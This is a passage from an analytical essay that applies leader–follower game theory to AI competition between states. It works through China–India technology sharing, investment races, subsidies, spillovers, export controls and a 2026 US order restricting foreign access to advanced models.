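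China does better by committing to a probability than it does in the simultaneous game, although it did worse by committing to a definite move. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that a leader who can commit to a probability gets at least as much as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. The result does not hold for definite choices. As Conitzer points out, nobody should commit to playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, but committing to play each move a third of the time does no harm.

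China offers to cooperate about half the time in both the simultaneous equilibrium and the best commitment. The gain from 7.6 to almost 8.5 comes from India, which chooses independent research every time under the commitment instead of two times in five.

India could use the same device by moving first and committing to join with a probability just under 3/5. China's best reply is then to offer every time, and India gets nearly 4.6. This is the only version of the game with the original payoffs in which India gets more than 4. Schelling observes that a chance of a large favour is roughly equivalent to a smaller one that is certain. Similarly, India might put just under three fifths of its programme into cooperation and keep the rest independent, although this would have the same effect only if the payoffs rose and fell in proportion.

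A state would find it hard to make such a commitment because the follower has to know the odds but not the result. If China tossed a fair coin in public before India chose, India would join after an offer and go alone after a refusal. China would then average 6.5, which is worse than simply withholding.

China must also be bound to these odds, because once India has gone alone, China would rather offer every time than withhold the offer in half the cases. Reputation does little to enforce the odds for a single decision, because observers cannot tell from one offer or refusal whether China kept to them. A licensing office that approves a known share of many similar applications would come closer to a binding commitment.

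Even then, India might misjudge the odds. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies followers that see only a limited number of the leader's moves, and finds that the ideal commitment can perform badly and the leader's advantage can disappear completely. Suppose India has seen three earlier decisions China made with the same odds, and joins if at least two were offers. If China offers with probability 0.49, India joins about 48% of the time, and China's average payoff falls from 8.47 to 7.77. Offering 40% of the time would raise that payoff to about 7.85, because India would mistake China for a likely partner less often.

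This fragility is typical. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that in almost all games where the leader's best commitment is to randomize, the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. If China offers with probability exactly 1/2, India does equally well by joining or going alone, but China gets 7 if India joins and 8.5 if it goes alone. China can protect itself by offering slightly less often. Offering with probability 0.45 lowers its payoff to 8.35 but makes going alone better for India by 0.1.

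China's gain from choosing a probability also depends on the doubtful payoff of 10 for a refused offer. If a refused offer were worth 7 to China, the same as making no offer, no probability would give China more than 7.

### Changing one payoff at a time

Because the payoffs are assumed, it is useful to know how far each one can move before the prediction changes. Each row of the table below changes one payoff and keeps the rest, except the last row, which changes India's payoff from going alone in both outcomes where it appears. China's choice comes first in each cell, and the states make definite choices unless marked "mixed".

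| Change | China moves first | India moves first | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Withhold, go alone | Offer, go alone | Mixed |
| Cooperation is worth 7.5 to China, not 6 | Offer, join | Offer, go alone | Mixed |
| Cooperation is worth 9 to China, not 6 | Offer, join | Offer, join | Offer, join |
| A refused offer is worth 6.5 to China, not 10 | Withhold, go alone | Withhold, go alone | Withhold, go alone |
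| Turning India away is worth 5 to China, not 8 | Withhold, go alone | Offer, join | Offer, join |
| Withholding while India goes alone is worth 5 to China, not 7 | Offer, join | Offer, go alone | Mixed |
| Cooperation is worth 3.5 to India, not 5 | Offer, go alone | Offer, go alone | Offer, go alone |
| Going alone is worth 2.5 to India, not 4 | Withhold, join | Withhold, join | Withhold, join |

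When China moves first, a change produces cooperation if it makes cooperation worth more to China than withholding while India goes alone. A larger fee from India could do this. If cooperation is worth 7.5 to China, it happens only when China moves first and cannot withdraw its offer, because China would still prefer the 8 it gets by turning India away. Above 8, China no longer has that incentive, and the order of moves stops mattering. The Fortune essay that compares AI competition to a stag hunt argues that cooperation can bring countries more than working alone, which for China would mean a payoff in this range.

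Turning India away might hurt China more than the original payoffs reflect, for example if other countries saw it and became reluctant to deal with China. If China's payoff from turning India away falls from 8 to 5, the two countries cooperate when they move simultaneously or when India goes first. But if China goes first, it still withholds, because it gets 7 by withholding and 6 by cooperating. India therefore has a reason to act before China does.

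India may also value cooperation less than the original payoffs imply. Kapoor and Saad describe India as wary of depending on foreign technology. If this wariness lowers its payoff from cooperation below 4, India refuses whatever China does, and China makes an offer because it expects a refusal. The original game with India moving first has the same outcome, so an observer could not tell the two cases apart from the countries' choices alone. They would call for different policies, because India distrusts the partnership in this case but would accept an offer it could rely on in the original game.

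In the last row, the follower has a poor outside option. Going alone is worth only 2.5 to India, so it seeks cooperation even though it knows China will withhold, and it ends up with 3. China has no reason to offer anything, because India will seek cooperation anyway.

Wu recommends a compromise in which China shares basic AI technology and keeps the most advanced for itself, and argues that both countries would benefit. When China moves first, this works only if partial sharing is worth more than 7 to China and more than 4 to India. Suppose China shares a fraction s of its technology and the payoffs change in proportion, so India gets 3 + 2s by joining and China gets 8 − 2s. India then gains only if s is above 1/2 and China only if s is below 1/2, so no fraction benefits both. The compromise needs technology that helps India a great deal and lowers China's payoff only slightly. Older models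 and basic tools might qualify, but this cannot be established from the payoffs in the paper.

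## Solving for how much each state invests

Governments decide how much to spend on AI as well as whether to spend, so a model of investment needs amounts in place of the two choices. Let x be one state's investment and y its rival's. The first state's payoff is

a·x − x²/2 − g·x·y

and the rival's has the same form with x and y swapped. The first term is the return, which is a for each unit invested. The second is the cost, which rises faster and faster because a state uses its best sites, suppliers and researchers first. In the third term, g measures the strength of rivalry. If g is positive, every unit the rival invests lowers the return on each of the state's own units by g. If g is negative, the rival's spending makes the state's own spending more productive. This version assumes that both states know a and g.

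### The best reply and the leader's optimum

One more unit of investment brings the state a − g·y and costs it x, which is the rate at which x²/2 grows. The state should keep investing until the two are equal, so its best reply is

x = a − g·y

The investments are therefore strategic substitutes if g is positive and complements if g is negative. A state that plays its best reply, x = a − g·y, gets a payoff of x² − x²/2 = x²/2.

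Suppose a is 12 for both states and g is 1/2. If the states choose simultaneously, each plays a best reply to the other, and since they are equal they invest the same amount, x. Then x = 12 − x/2, so each invests 8 and gets a payoff of 32.

Now suppose one state leads. It knows that the follower will invest 12 − x/2, so it can work backward:

1. Put the follower's reply into the leader's payoff: 12x − x²/2 − ½·x·(12 − x/2).
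2. Multiply out: 6x − x²/4.
3. Find where the rate of change, 6 − x/2, is zero. This happens at x = 12.
4. Put 12 into the follower's best reply, which gives 6.

The leader gets 36, which is 4 more than in simultaneous play, and the follower gets 18, which is 14 less. The leader invests more than 8 because each extra unit makes the follower cut its own investment by half a unit.

This works only if the leader is bound to its choice, as in the market that Jiang and colleagues studied. If the leader could cut its investment unnoticed after the follower had chosen, it would invest 9 and get 40.5.

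### When the rival's spending helps

If g is −1/2, each state's best reply is to invest 12 plus half of what the other invests. When both states move at the same time, each invests 24 and gets a payoff of 288. When one state leads, the same four steps give its payoff as 18x − x²/4, which is highest at x = 36. The follower then invests 30.

| | Simultaneous investments | Payoffs | Leader's and follower's investments | Payoffs |
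|---|---|---|---|---|
| **g = 1/2** | 8, 8 | 32, 32 | 12, 6 | 36, 18 |
| **g = −1/2** | 24, 24 | 288, 288 | 36, 30 | 324, 450 |

When the two states' investments are complements, both gain from having a leader, but the follower gains much more. The leader has to invest more than its own best reply, which would be 27, to raise the follower's investment. The follower benefits from the leader's spending and invests the amount that is best for itself.

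Esther Gal-Or's *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985) proved the general rule that, with two identical players, the leader earns more than the follower if the follower's best reply slopes downward, and less if it slopes upward. Chuman's *Comparing Cournot and Stackelberg Duopoly* (2010) adds simultaneous play to the comparison. As long as the follower's reply is not too steep, the payoffs from highest to lowest are leader, simultaneous, follower for substitutes and follower, leader, simultaneous for complements, which matches both rows of the table.

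*Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that, under fairly mild conditions, a follower among equals earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. Equal states therefore care strongly about the order of moves. Under Hamilton and Slutsky's early-or-late rules, no leader emerges when g is 1/2, as with two firms choosing output. When g is −1/2, one state will lead, but each would prefer the other to do so.

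Real research has several stages, and heavier spending at one stage is weak evidence of who benefits overall. In Reinganum's *A Two-Stage Model of Research and Development with Endogenous Second-Mover Advantages* (1985), the leader invests less in research than each follower but expects more revenue from the whole game.

### Keeping a weaker rival out

States are seldom equal. If the follower's return is b, while the leader's stays at 12 and g at 1/2, the follower's best reply is b − x/2. The leader's payoff becomes (12 − b/2)x − x²/4, which is highest at x = 24 − b. The follower then invests 1.5b − 12, which is above zero only if b is above 8.

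If b is below 8, the leader does best by keeping the follower out. The follower invests nothing once x reaches 2b, because its return on the first unit is then zero. Without a rival, the leader would invest 12 and get 72. If b is 6 or less, investing 12 is enough to keep the follower out. If b is between 6 and 8, the leader has to invest 2b, which is more than it would invest without a rival.

| Follower's return, b | Leader invests | Follower invests | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
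|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| 10 | 14 | 3 | 49 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| 7 | 14 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 72 | 0 |

The leader spends most when the follower's return is two thirds of its own. A stronger follower is too expensive to exclude, and a weaker one can be excluded with less spending. A jump in the leader's spending could therefore mean either that a rival has become a serious threat or that a serious rival has weakened enough to be worth excluding.

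When b is 7, investing 14 instead of 12 would lower the leader's payoff by 2 if the follower stayed out either way. But if the leader invested only 12, the follower would enter with an investment of 1 and the leader would get 66, so the leader does better by investing 14 to keep the follower out. As with Spence and Dixit's expensive plant, the follower stays out only if it believes the investment of 14 is permanent.

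Trained models are a poor tool for this kind of deterrence because they lose value quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from many developers. A new frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and about 96% within a year, although its weights had not changed. The capability a developer carried into its later models lost value more slowly, at roughly 40 to 50% a year. Data centres probably commit a state for longer, since the largest technology firms write off their servers over five or six years.

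The cut-off points also depend heavily on g. If g is above about 0.62, the leader shuts out even a follower with the same return as its own. At g = 0.8, the leader invests 15 and gets a payoff of 67.5, compared with 22 in simultaneous play. Nobody has measured g for two states investing in AI, so we can't tell from the model whether the United States could invest enough to make China drop out. China's models were only months behind American ones in late 2026, which makes exclusion look unlikely. Most middle powers would probably stay out of frontier training however much the leader spent.

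A leader can also keep a rival from winning customers without outspending it. In Xu, Wang and colleagues' *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), an established developer sells model access to a firm that builds applications, knowing a competitor will arrive later. The firm gets better at adapting the developer's model with use. If this learning is strong, the developer charges a low fee at first so the firm builds experience it would lose by switching. If learning is weaker but keeping the firm is still worthwhile, the developer keeps its fee high and publishes less technical information, because some of that information would make the competitor's model easier to adopt. A frontrunner that offers foreign governments cheap access to its models may be using the first strategy.

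### The price of the follower's cooperation

Early investment also reduces how much an agreement has to give the follower. Any agreement has to give the follower at least its outside option, which in the equal case with g at 1/2 is 32 if the states invest simultaneously and 18 if the leader has already invested 12.

In this case, the two states' combined payoff is 12T − T²/2, where T is their total investment. It reaches its maximum of 72 when T is 12. If the states negotiate before either has invested, the follower needs at least 32 to agree, so the leader can keep at most 40. If the leader has already invested 12, the best agreement is for the follower to invest nothing in exchange for at least 18, and the leader can keep up to 54. The payment could be money, access to the leader's models or a share of the market.

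A state that wants an agreement may therefore still have reason to invest heavily first, and its rival may misread that as a refusal to cooperate. The tactic is also dangerous because if both states try it and each invests 12, both get nothing, like Wako and Ohta's retailers.

With complements, investing first instead raises the follower's outside option, from 288 to 450 when g is −1/2. The leader still gains from its own investment, but the follower will ask for more before it accepts any restriction.

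### When governments subsidise their firms

In many countries private firms make most AI investments, and the government can only influence them. Barbara Spencer and James Brander showed in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983) how this influence can turn a national firm into a leader. In their model the governments first set research subsidies, then the firms choose their research and finally their output. The two firms move simultaneously, but a subsidy that everyone can see commits the firm that receives it to doing more research.

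The same argument holds in the investment game. Suppose two firms with a = 12 and g = 1/2 invest simultaneously, and one government pays its firm 3 for each unit it invests. That firm's best reply rises to 15 − y/2, so it invests 12 and the foreign firm invests 6, the same amounts as the leader and follower earlier. The subsidised firm makes 72, including the subsidy of 36, so its country gains 36 overall, compared with 32 without the subsidy.

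The foreign government can do the same. When each government sets the best subsidy for its own country given the other's, both pay 2.4 per unit. Each firm invests 9.6, and each country gets about 23. Neither government wants to stop alone, because its country would then get about 20.5. Both countries would do better with no subsidies, and better still if each government taxed investment at 3 per unit, which would cut each firm's investment to 6 and give each country 36.

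The result depends on g being positive. If the foreign firm's research made the home firm's more productive, the two governments together would want more investment than the firms choose on their own. The calculation also leaves out customers in other countries, who might benefit from the extra research. Still, rivalry and a subsidy that the other side can see are enough to explain why two governments might both subsidise AI and both regret it.

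### Spillovers and joint research

A spillover is the part of one state's research that benefits another without payment. If spillovers are large enough, they change the sign of g. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out how large they have to be in a model of two firms that choose their research first and their output second. One unit of research lowers a firm's own production cost by 1 for each item it makes, and its rival's by β, which lies between 0 and 1. The firm's output is then proportional to

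M + (2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y

where x is its own research, y is its rival's, and M is the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the original production cost.

Each unit of the rival's research cuts the firm's costs by β, but it also cuts the rival's own costs by 1, which makes the rival a tougher competitor. The firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own costs as to its rival's, so the rival's research harms the firm if β is below 1/2 and helps it if β is above 1/2. Because profit before research costs grows with the square of output, the rival's research also makes the firm want to do less research in the first case and more in the second. So g is positive when β is below 1/2 and negative when β is above 1/2.

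D'Aspremont and Jacquemin then let the firms choose their research jointly, to maximise their combined profit, while they go on competing for customers. Europe's ESPRIT programme for information technology worked roughly like this. The amounts of research per firm are:

- separate research: M(2 − β) / [k − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- joint research: M(1 + β) / [k − (1 + β)²]

k is larger when research is more expensive or when prices fall faster as output grows. The two formulas give the same amount when β is 1/2. In the table, M and k are both 9.

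| Spillover, β | Separate research per firm | Joint research per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 2.81 |

A firm that decides alone ignores what its research does to the other. When spillovers are small, it mostly does harm, so firms that decide together cut back. When spillovers are large, it mostly helps, so they do more. The investment game gives the same pattern. With g at 1/2, joint planning lowers each state's investment from 8 to 6, and with g at −1/4 it raises it from 16 to 24. (With g at −1/2 the joint payoff grows without limit, which is a reason not to take the model literally for large amounts.)

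An agreement between governments to do AI research together could therefore speed the technology up or slow it down, depending on how much each already learns from the other. By d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's measure of welfare, firms that do research separately always do too little of it. Their 1990 erratum corrects the original article's ranking for small spillovers, showing that when β is 0.4 or less, separate research comes closer to the ideal amount than either form of cooperation they study. Their welfare measure counts only the gains to producers and consumers, so the ranking could change if the research also created a danger that everyone shared.

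States have some control over β because they can decide what to publish. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models developers that care about their position relative to their best rival. Such a developer publishes its model only if it gains at least as much from outside contributors as its best rival gains from the publication. A laggard meets this condition more easily, since the frontrunner has little to learn from it.

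### Which sign fits which kind of AI spending

The sign of g shows both whether the rival's spending hurts the state and whether it makes the state want to spend less. These two effects occur together in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, but they don't for some kinds of AI spending.

| | Rival's spending makes the state want to spend less | Rival's spending makes the state want to spend more |
|---|---|---|
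| **Rival's spending hurts** | Capacity for selling AI services abroad (g above 0) | Cyber attack and defence |
| **Rival's spending helps** | Published tests that others can reuse | Basic research with large spillovers (g below 0) |

A positive g suits data centres built to serve customers in other countries, because the two states compete for the same buyers and each one's orders raise the price of chips and electricity for the other. It also suits applied product development, whose results are easier to keep private.

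A negative g suits basic research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's erratum suggests that generic research spills over more than specific, applied development, and that spillovers are larger between partners in an agreement than between outsiders. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, adjusts for the fact that separate firms ignore the benefits their research brings to others. But a spillover alone does not make g negative, because those benefits may lead others to do less themselves. If one state publishes a good test for dangerous capabilities, for example, another may use it and spend its money elsewhere. A leader would then have reason to invest less and let the follower pay for the work.

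Cyber spending both harms rivals and encourages escalation. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a defender and an attacker both invest in AI, and one effect of the attacker's AI is to erode the defender's. The more AI the defender deploys, the more the attacker can erode, so the defender's spending increases the attacker's return. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, suggests that arms races may arise more generally if governments base their decisions on an adversary's relative power in AI.

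Adding one term lets the investment game cover this case. Suppose g is −1/2, so each state still invests more when its rival does, but each also loses 20 for every unit the rival invests. The best reply remains 12 + y/2, because a state cannot reduce this harm by changing its own investment. In simultaneous play each invests 24 and gets −192, which is worse than the 0 each would get if neither invested. A leader would cut its investment to 16 and the follower would reply with 20, improving their payoffs to −176 for the leader and −120 for the follower. With this harm, a leader that can bind itself should visibly spend less, whereas in the original game with g at −1/2 it should spend more.

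The race to build the best general-purpose model is harder to classify. Rivals almost certainly hurt each other, since in the sales data that Zhang, Zhang and Xu collected, newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the revenue share that a frontier model lost. But it is unclear whether this makes a developer spend less or more. One that falls behind might give up because it has less to gain, or spend more to catch up.

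Their estimates also conflict with the smooth costs and returns of the investment game. When three developers are level, each has about 27% of the market. One that moves slightly ahead rises to 46%, a gain of 19 points, while one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14%, a loss of 13. A developer whose rivals keep pace would therefore rather jump ahead or drop back than stay level with them. The estimates are for firms whose customers can switch easily, and states may behave differently. But if the same holds between states, the frontier race would be better described as a choice between surging and holding back than by a formula in which each state adjusts its spending gradually.

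## Adding technology sharing, export controls and several followers

In the games so far, the leader has offered its technology, withheld it, or chosen how much to invest. Real offers usually come with terms, such as a fee or a promise by the follower to give something up. These terms change the follower's payoff from accepting, and the leader can also lower the follower's payoff from refusing. A second supplier can change the follower's payoffs too.

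### What a fee can buy

When China moves first in the China–India game, it withholds and India goes alone, which gives China a payoff of 7 and India 4. Successful cooperation would give China 6 and India 5, the same total of 11.

Suppose the payoffs are amounts in a common unit and India could pay China a fee, f, on top of the patent fee they already include. Cooperation would then give India 5 − f and China 6 + f. India gains only if f is below 1 and China only if f is above 1, so no fee leaves both better off.

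If cooperation is worth 7 to India instead of 5, the total rises to 13, and any fee between 1 and 3 leaves both states better off. As the leader, China can set the fee just under 3 and leave India with barely more than it would get alone.

The timing of the payment also matters, because China gets 8 if it turns India away after India has joined. If India pays in advance, China can keep the money and still withhold the technology. If India pays on delivery, China gets 6 + f by sharing and 8 by withholding, so a fee between 2 and 3 makes sharing worthwhile even if China's offer isn't binding. India then needs a way to guarantee payment, such as leaving the money with a third party.

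An export control instead lowers the value of India's outside option. With the original payoffs, suppose China can restrict India's supply of chips without reducing its own payoff, so that going alone is worth 3 to India instead of 4. India will now pay up to 2 for cooperation, and China still needs at least 1. A deal is now possible, but it leaves India with less than the 4 it had before the restriction.

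Allowing payments gives another reason to doubt the payoff of 10 that Wu assigns to China for a refused offer. China could make its offer in public and secretly pay India slightly more than 1 to refuse. India would get just over 5 and China nearly 9, so both would gain from an offer that China didn't intend India to accept.

### Paying in technology instead of money

*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies a bargain in which the laggard stops pursuing one technology and the frontrunner shares other discoveries in return. The model has two states and many rounds, and the frontrunner starts one or more discoveries ahead. A further discovery will produce transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, but neither state knows in advance which discovery it will be. The first state to reach transformative AI wins, and the race ends.

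Each round has three steps:

1. Both states choose simultaneously whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. They see whether either has made a discovery, reached transformative AI, or caused an accident. An accident harms both states, whoever caused it.
3. The state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

A discovery that only one state has is worth α per round to that state. Once both have it, each gets α/2 per round, so a frontrunner that shares a discovery loses α/2 in every later round.

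Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the frontrunner makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both return to what they would have done without it, which is usually to race. The frontrunner is certain to win and avoids accidents caused by the laggard. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research.

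The size of the gap determines whether both states keep to the bargain. In Stafford and Trager's main numerical example, α is 0.9, each round of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of leading to transformative AI. The winner then gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4. With these numbers, the bargain holds only if the gap is two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking that it prefers to race. If the gap is three or more, the frontrunner is so likely to win anyway that it stops sharing.

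They call this the Goldilocks effect. The range of gaps that work can be wider with other parameter values. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, there is no upper limit on the gap, because a laggard far enough behind will either accept a bargain or give up. If ordinary discoveries are worth a great deal, no gap works.

Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's loss from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a bargain at any gap, but the frontrunner never shares its technology because it has too little to fear from a race. By contrast, in the one-shot game of restraint and racing, a bigger prize for racing alone made restraint harder.

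Paying the laggard in cash to stay out of the race is often less reliable than sharing technology with it. The frontrunner keeps making discoveries while the laggard makes none, so the gap grows. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to race even without the money, and the frontrunner would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing shortly before that point. The frontrunner can foresee that too and would stop paying even earlier, and by backward induction the arrangement never starts. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it preserves the laggard's ability to resume the race. Cash works better in some versions of the model, but sharing technology works better when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off.

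Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the text, and the final version of June 1968 promised access to civilian nuclear technology. On this reading, the objectors were close enough to a bomb that offering them this access was worthwhile, but far enough away that they would accept it. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that other scholars doubt the United States meant to make such a bargain, and that some studies found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

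An AI bargain would require more of the laggard than the treaty did. In the model, the laggard accepts that it will eventually lose the race for transformative AI and suffer the harm of losing. Salib argues that China will not accept permanent second place, which implies that it would refuse such a bargain. It is also unclear whether the current gap is the right size, because nobody knows how many discoveries a lag of three to seven months represents.

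### When the frontrunner would rather block

A laggard can also use the frontrunner's technology to arm itself. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models this with a technology that makes a country better at producing both weapons and consumer goods. First, the frontrunner declares whether it will share the technology and the laggard declares whether it will accept. After seeing the result, both countries simultaneously divide their resources between weapons and goods.

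With probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes its own goods. Otherwise they fight over everything that both have produced, and each gets a share equal to its share of the weapons. If the frontrunner makes G₁ weapons and X₁ goods and the laggard makes G₂ and X₂, the frontrunner's expected payoff is

σ·X₁ + (1 − σ)·(X₁ + X₂)·G₁/(G₁ + G₂)

The table shows what this implies if conflict is certain (σ = 0), the two countries have equal resources, and the frontrunner's technology level is 100.

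| Laggard's technology | Frontrunner's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 18 |
| 12.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |

A laggard whose technology is below a third of the frontrunner's makes only weapons, because it gains more by seizing goods than by producing them. If its technology improves but stays below a third, it makes more weapons and the frontrunner's payoff falls. Above a third, the laggard also produces goods, so there is more to divide and the frontrunner's payoff recovers.

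A complete transfer moves both countries to the last row, where the frontrunner gets 50, so the frontrunner blocks it if the laggard starts below 12.5. This cut-off falls to about 5 if peace and conflict are equally likely, and if peace is certain the frontrunner has no reason to block the transfer. If conflict is certain and the laggard can absorb only enough technology to reach 60% of the frontrunner's level, the cut-off rises from 12.5 to 22.5. If it can reach only a third, the frontrunner never gains from sharing. Camacho and colleagues call the result a low-technology trap, because the countries furthest behind are the most likely to stay behind.

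China's AI models are only months behind those of the United States. If that reflects its technology more generally, this version of the model predicts that the United States would share technology with China, but it restricted chip exports instead. Camacho and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which is that if extra resources add less and less to the output of goods, the frontrunner may lose from any improvement in the laggard's technology, however close the two already are. The model also leaves out the prize for being first, and that prize is a large part of why the two countries compete.

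To test the theory, Camacho and colleagues use 62,176 observations of patents that inventors from one country applied for in another between 1995 and 2018. Patents are their proxy for technology transfer, and sanctions are their proxy for conflict. Countries in the top half of the world's patent distribution count as frontrunners and the rest as laggards. Sanctions alone had no significant effect on patent flows. But for flows from frontrunners to laggards under sanctions, a gap twice as wide was associated with about 6% fewer patents. A laggard with twice as many patents, which they treat as a sign of its ability to absorb technology, received about 17% more.

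These results fit the theory but are only indirect evidence for it. The main regression does not separately measure how the gap affects frontrunners and laggards when there are no sanctions, so it cannot show that conflict makes the gap matter. The patents also cover every kind of technology, and the data end four years before the 2022 chip controls.

### Preparing for a dominant state's demands

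The most powerful country can be the follower, with the countries that depend on it moving first as leaders. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant state that controls something other countries need, such as an international payment system. Every country first sets its own policies, which can include subsidising a home alternative or limiting the use of the dominant state's system. The dominant state then makes demands and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses.

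A country complies if it loses less by meeting the demands than by losing access. The dominant state can therefore demand at most the difference between what the country gets with access and what it would get from its outside option.

For example, suppose access to the dominant state's AI is worth 10 to a country and its home alternative is worth 4. The dominant state can demand 6, which leaves the country with 4. If the country can first spend 2 to raise the value of its home alternative to 7, the dominant state can demand only 3, and the country ends up with 5 after subtracting the 2 it spent. It therefore invests, even though it never uses the alternative and the spending lowers the two states' combined payoff by 2.

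The dominant state can do better by limiting itself. If it commits in advance to demand no more than 4, the country keeps 6 without investing. That is more than the 5 it would get by investing, so it does not build the alternative, and the dominant state gets 4 instead of 3. Any limit between 3 and 5 leaves both better off. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international institutions can make such a limit binding, so a dominant state may support rules that bind only itself.

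In their basic model, the waste is greater than in this example. A payment system is more useful when more countries use it, so each country that leaves makes it less useful to the rest. All of them end up relying entirely on their home systems, and all would have been better off without the coercion and the defence against it. AI may work somewhat differently. Revenue from foreign users helps pay for the next model, but a chatbot user gains much less from other users than a bank gains from other banks on the same payment network.

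Clayton and colleagues also find that a supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control. A country that gets 95% of an input from the dominant state has 5% left after a cut-off, while one that gets 85% has 15% left, three times as much. A small amount of diversification can therefore make a country much more secure.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recounts that less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

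On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign access to Fable, the more widely used model, resumed on 1 July with tighter safeguards. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators regarded the restrictions as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls had covered chip shipments and transfers of model weights.

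In the technology game, this corresponds to a leader that withdraws its technology after the follower has joined. The follower joins only if it thinks the chance of keeping access is above 1/2, the same threshold as when the leader offers technology with a set probability. If a good open-weight model raises the value of going alone from 2 to 2.5, the chance has to be above 3/4. The order gave every foreign government a reason to lower its estimate of that chance, while open models were improving what each government could do alone.

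The order does not seem to have been coercion in Clayton and colleagues' sense, because the United States made no known demand of the countries that lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the trigger was the discovery of a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. But a government that has built its services on a foreign model loses those services when access is cut off, whatever the motive. The exemption for trusted partners also showed that the United States could restore access selectively, which would let it attach demands next time.

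Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000, it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars in total on their own systems. By this logic, the United States would have done better to set out in advance when it could cut off an ally, like the dominant state that limits its demands to 4. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate such guarantees. Because Washington reversed its chip rules so quickly, a guarantee would need more support than one administration's promise.

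It is too early to say whether the order drove countries away. The European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, in late June, weeks after the order. This suggests that the EU is moving closer to the United States rather than away from it, although the timing alone does not show why it joined.

### Adding a rival leader

In the version of the China–India game where cooperation is worth 7 to India, China could charge nearly 3 if it had no rival. If the United States also offers India terms worth 6, China has to leave India with at least 6, so it can charge at most 1.

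The rival might also lower China's payoff if the deal fails from 7 to 5, because India would join the United States instead of going alone. China gets 6 from cooperation without a fee, so it would now pay India up to 1 to cooperate.

The second effect can produce cooperation that no fee could. In the original game, cooperation was worth only 5 to India, and China preferred to withhold. If withholding would lead India to cooperate with the United States instead and leave China with 5, China prefers to share even without a fee. India accepts as long as the American terms are worth less than 5 to it. A follower with two potential partners can therefore do much better than a follower with one, even if it never accepts the second offer.

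But a second supplier may not appear. *Pecuniary Externality, Ideology and Sphere of Influence* (2022) models two superpowers that enter one after the other and small countries that can join a club around either. If the small countries' dependence is low, no dominant power emerges. If it is moderate, the first superpower deters the second and dominates alone, even though they differ only in timing. If it is high, both superpowers form clubs of the same size. This last case looks most like AI in late 2026.

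### Aligning, hedging and specialising

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that middle powers align with one superpower, hedge by using AI from several countries, specialise in part of the supply chain, or share sovereignty with other countries.

Aligning means accepting one leader's terms in return for better access. The United Arab Emirates, for example, secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus and accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The leader may demand more once the follower has no alternative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter that came to light in August 2026. Under the draft, recipients could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was WAICO,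 China's AI cooperation body, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing up to Pax Silica. Nobody outside the department knew whether it would send the letter. Such a rule would worsen a follower's outside option and so allow the leader to demand more.

Hedging improves the outside option, and open-weight models are the cheapest hedge. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running such models for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas training at the frontier costs billions. Open-weight models can still need a lot of hardware. Commey notes that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips.

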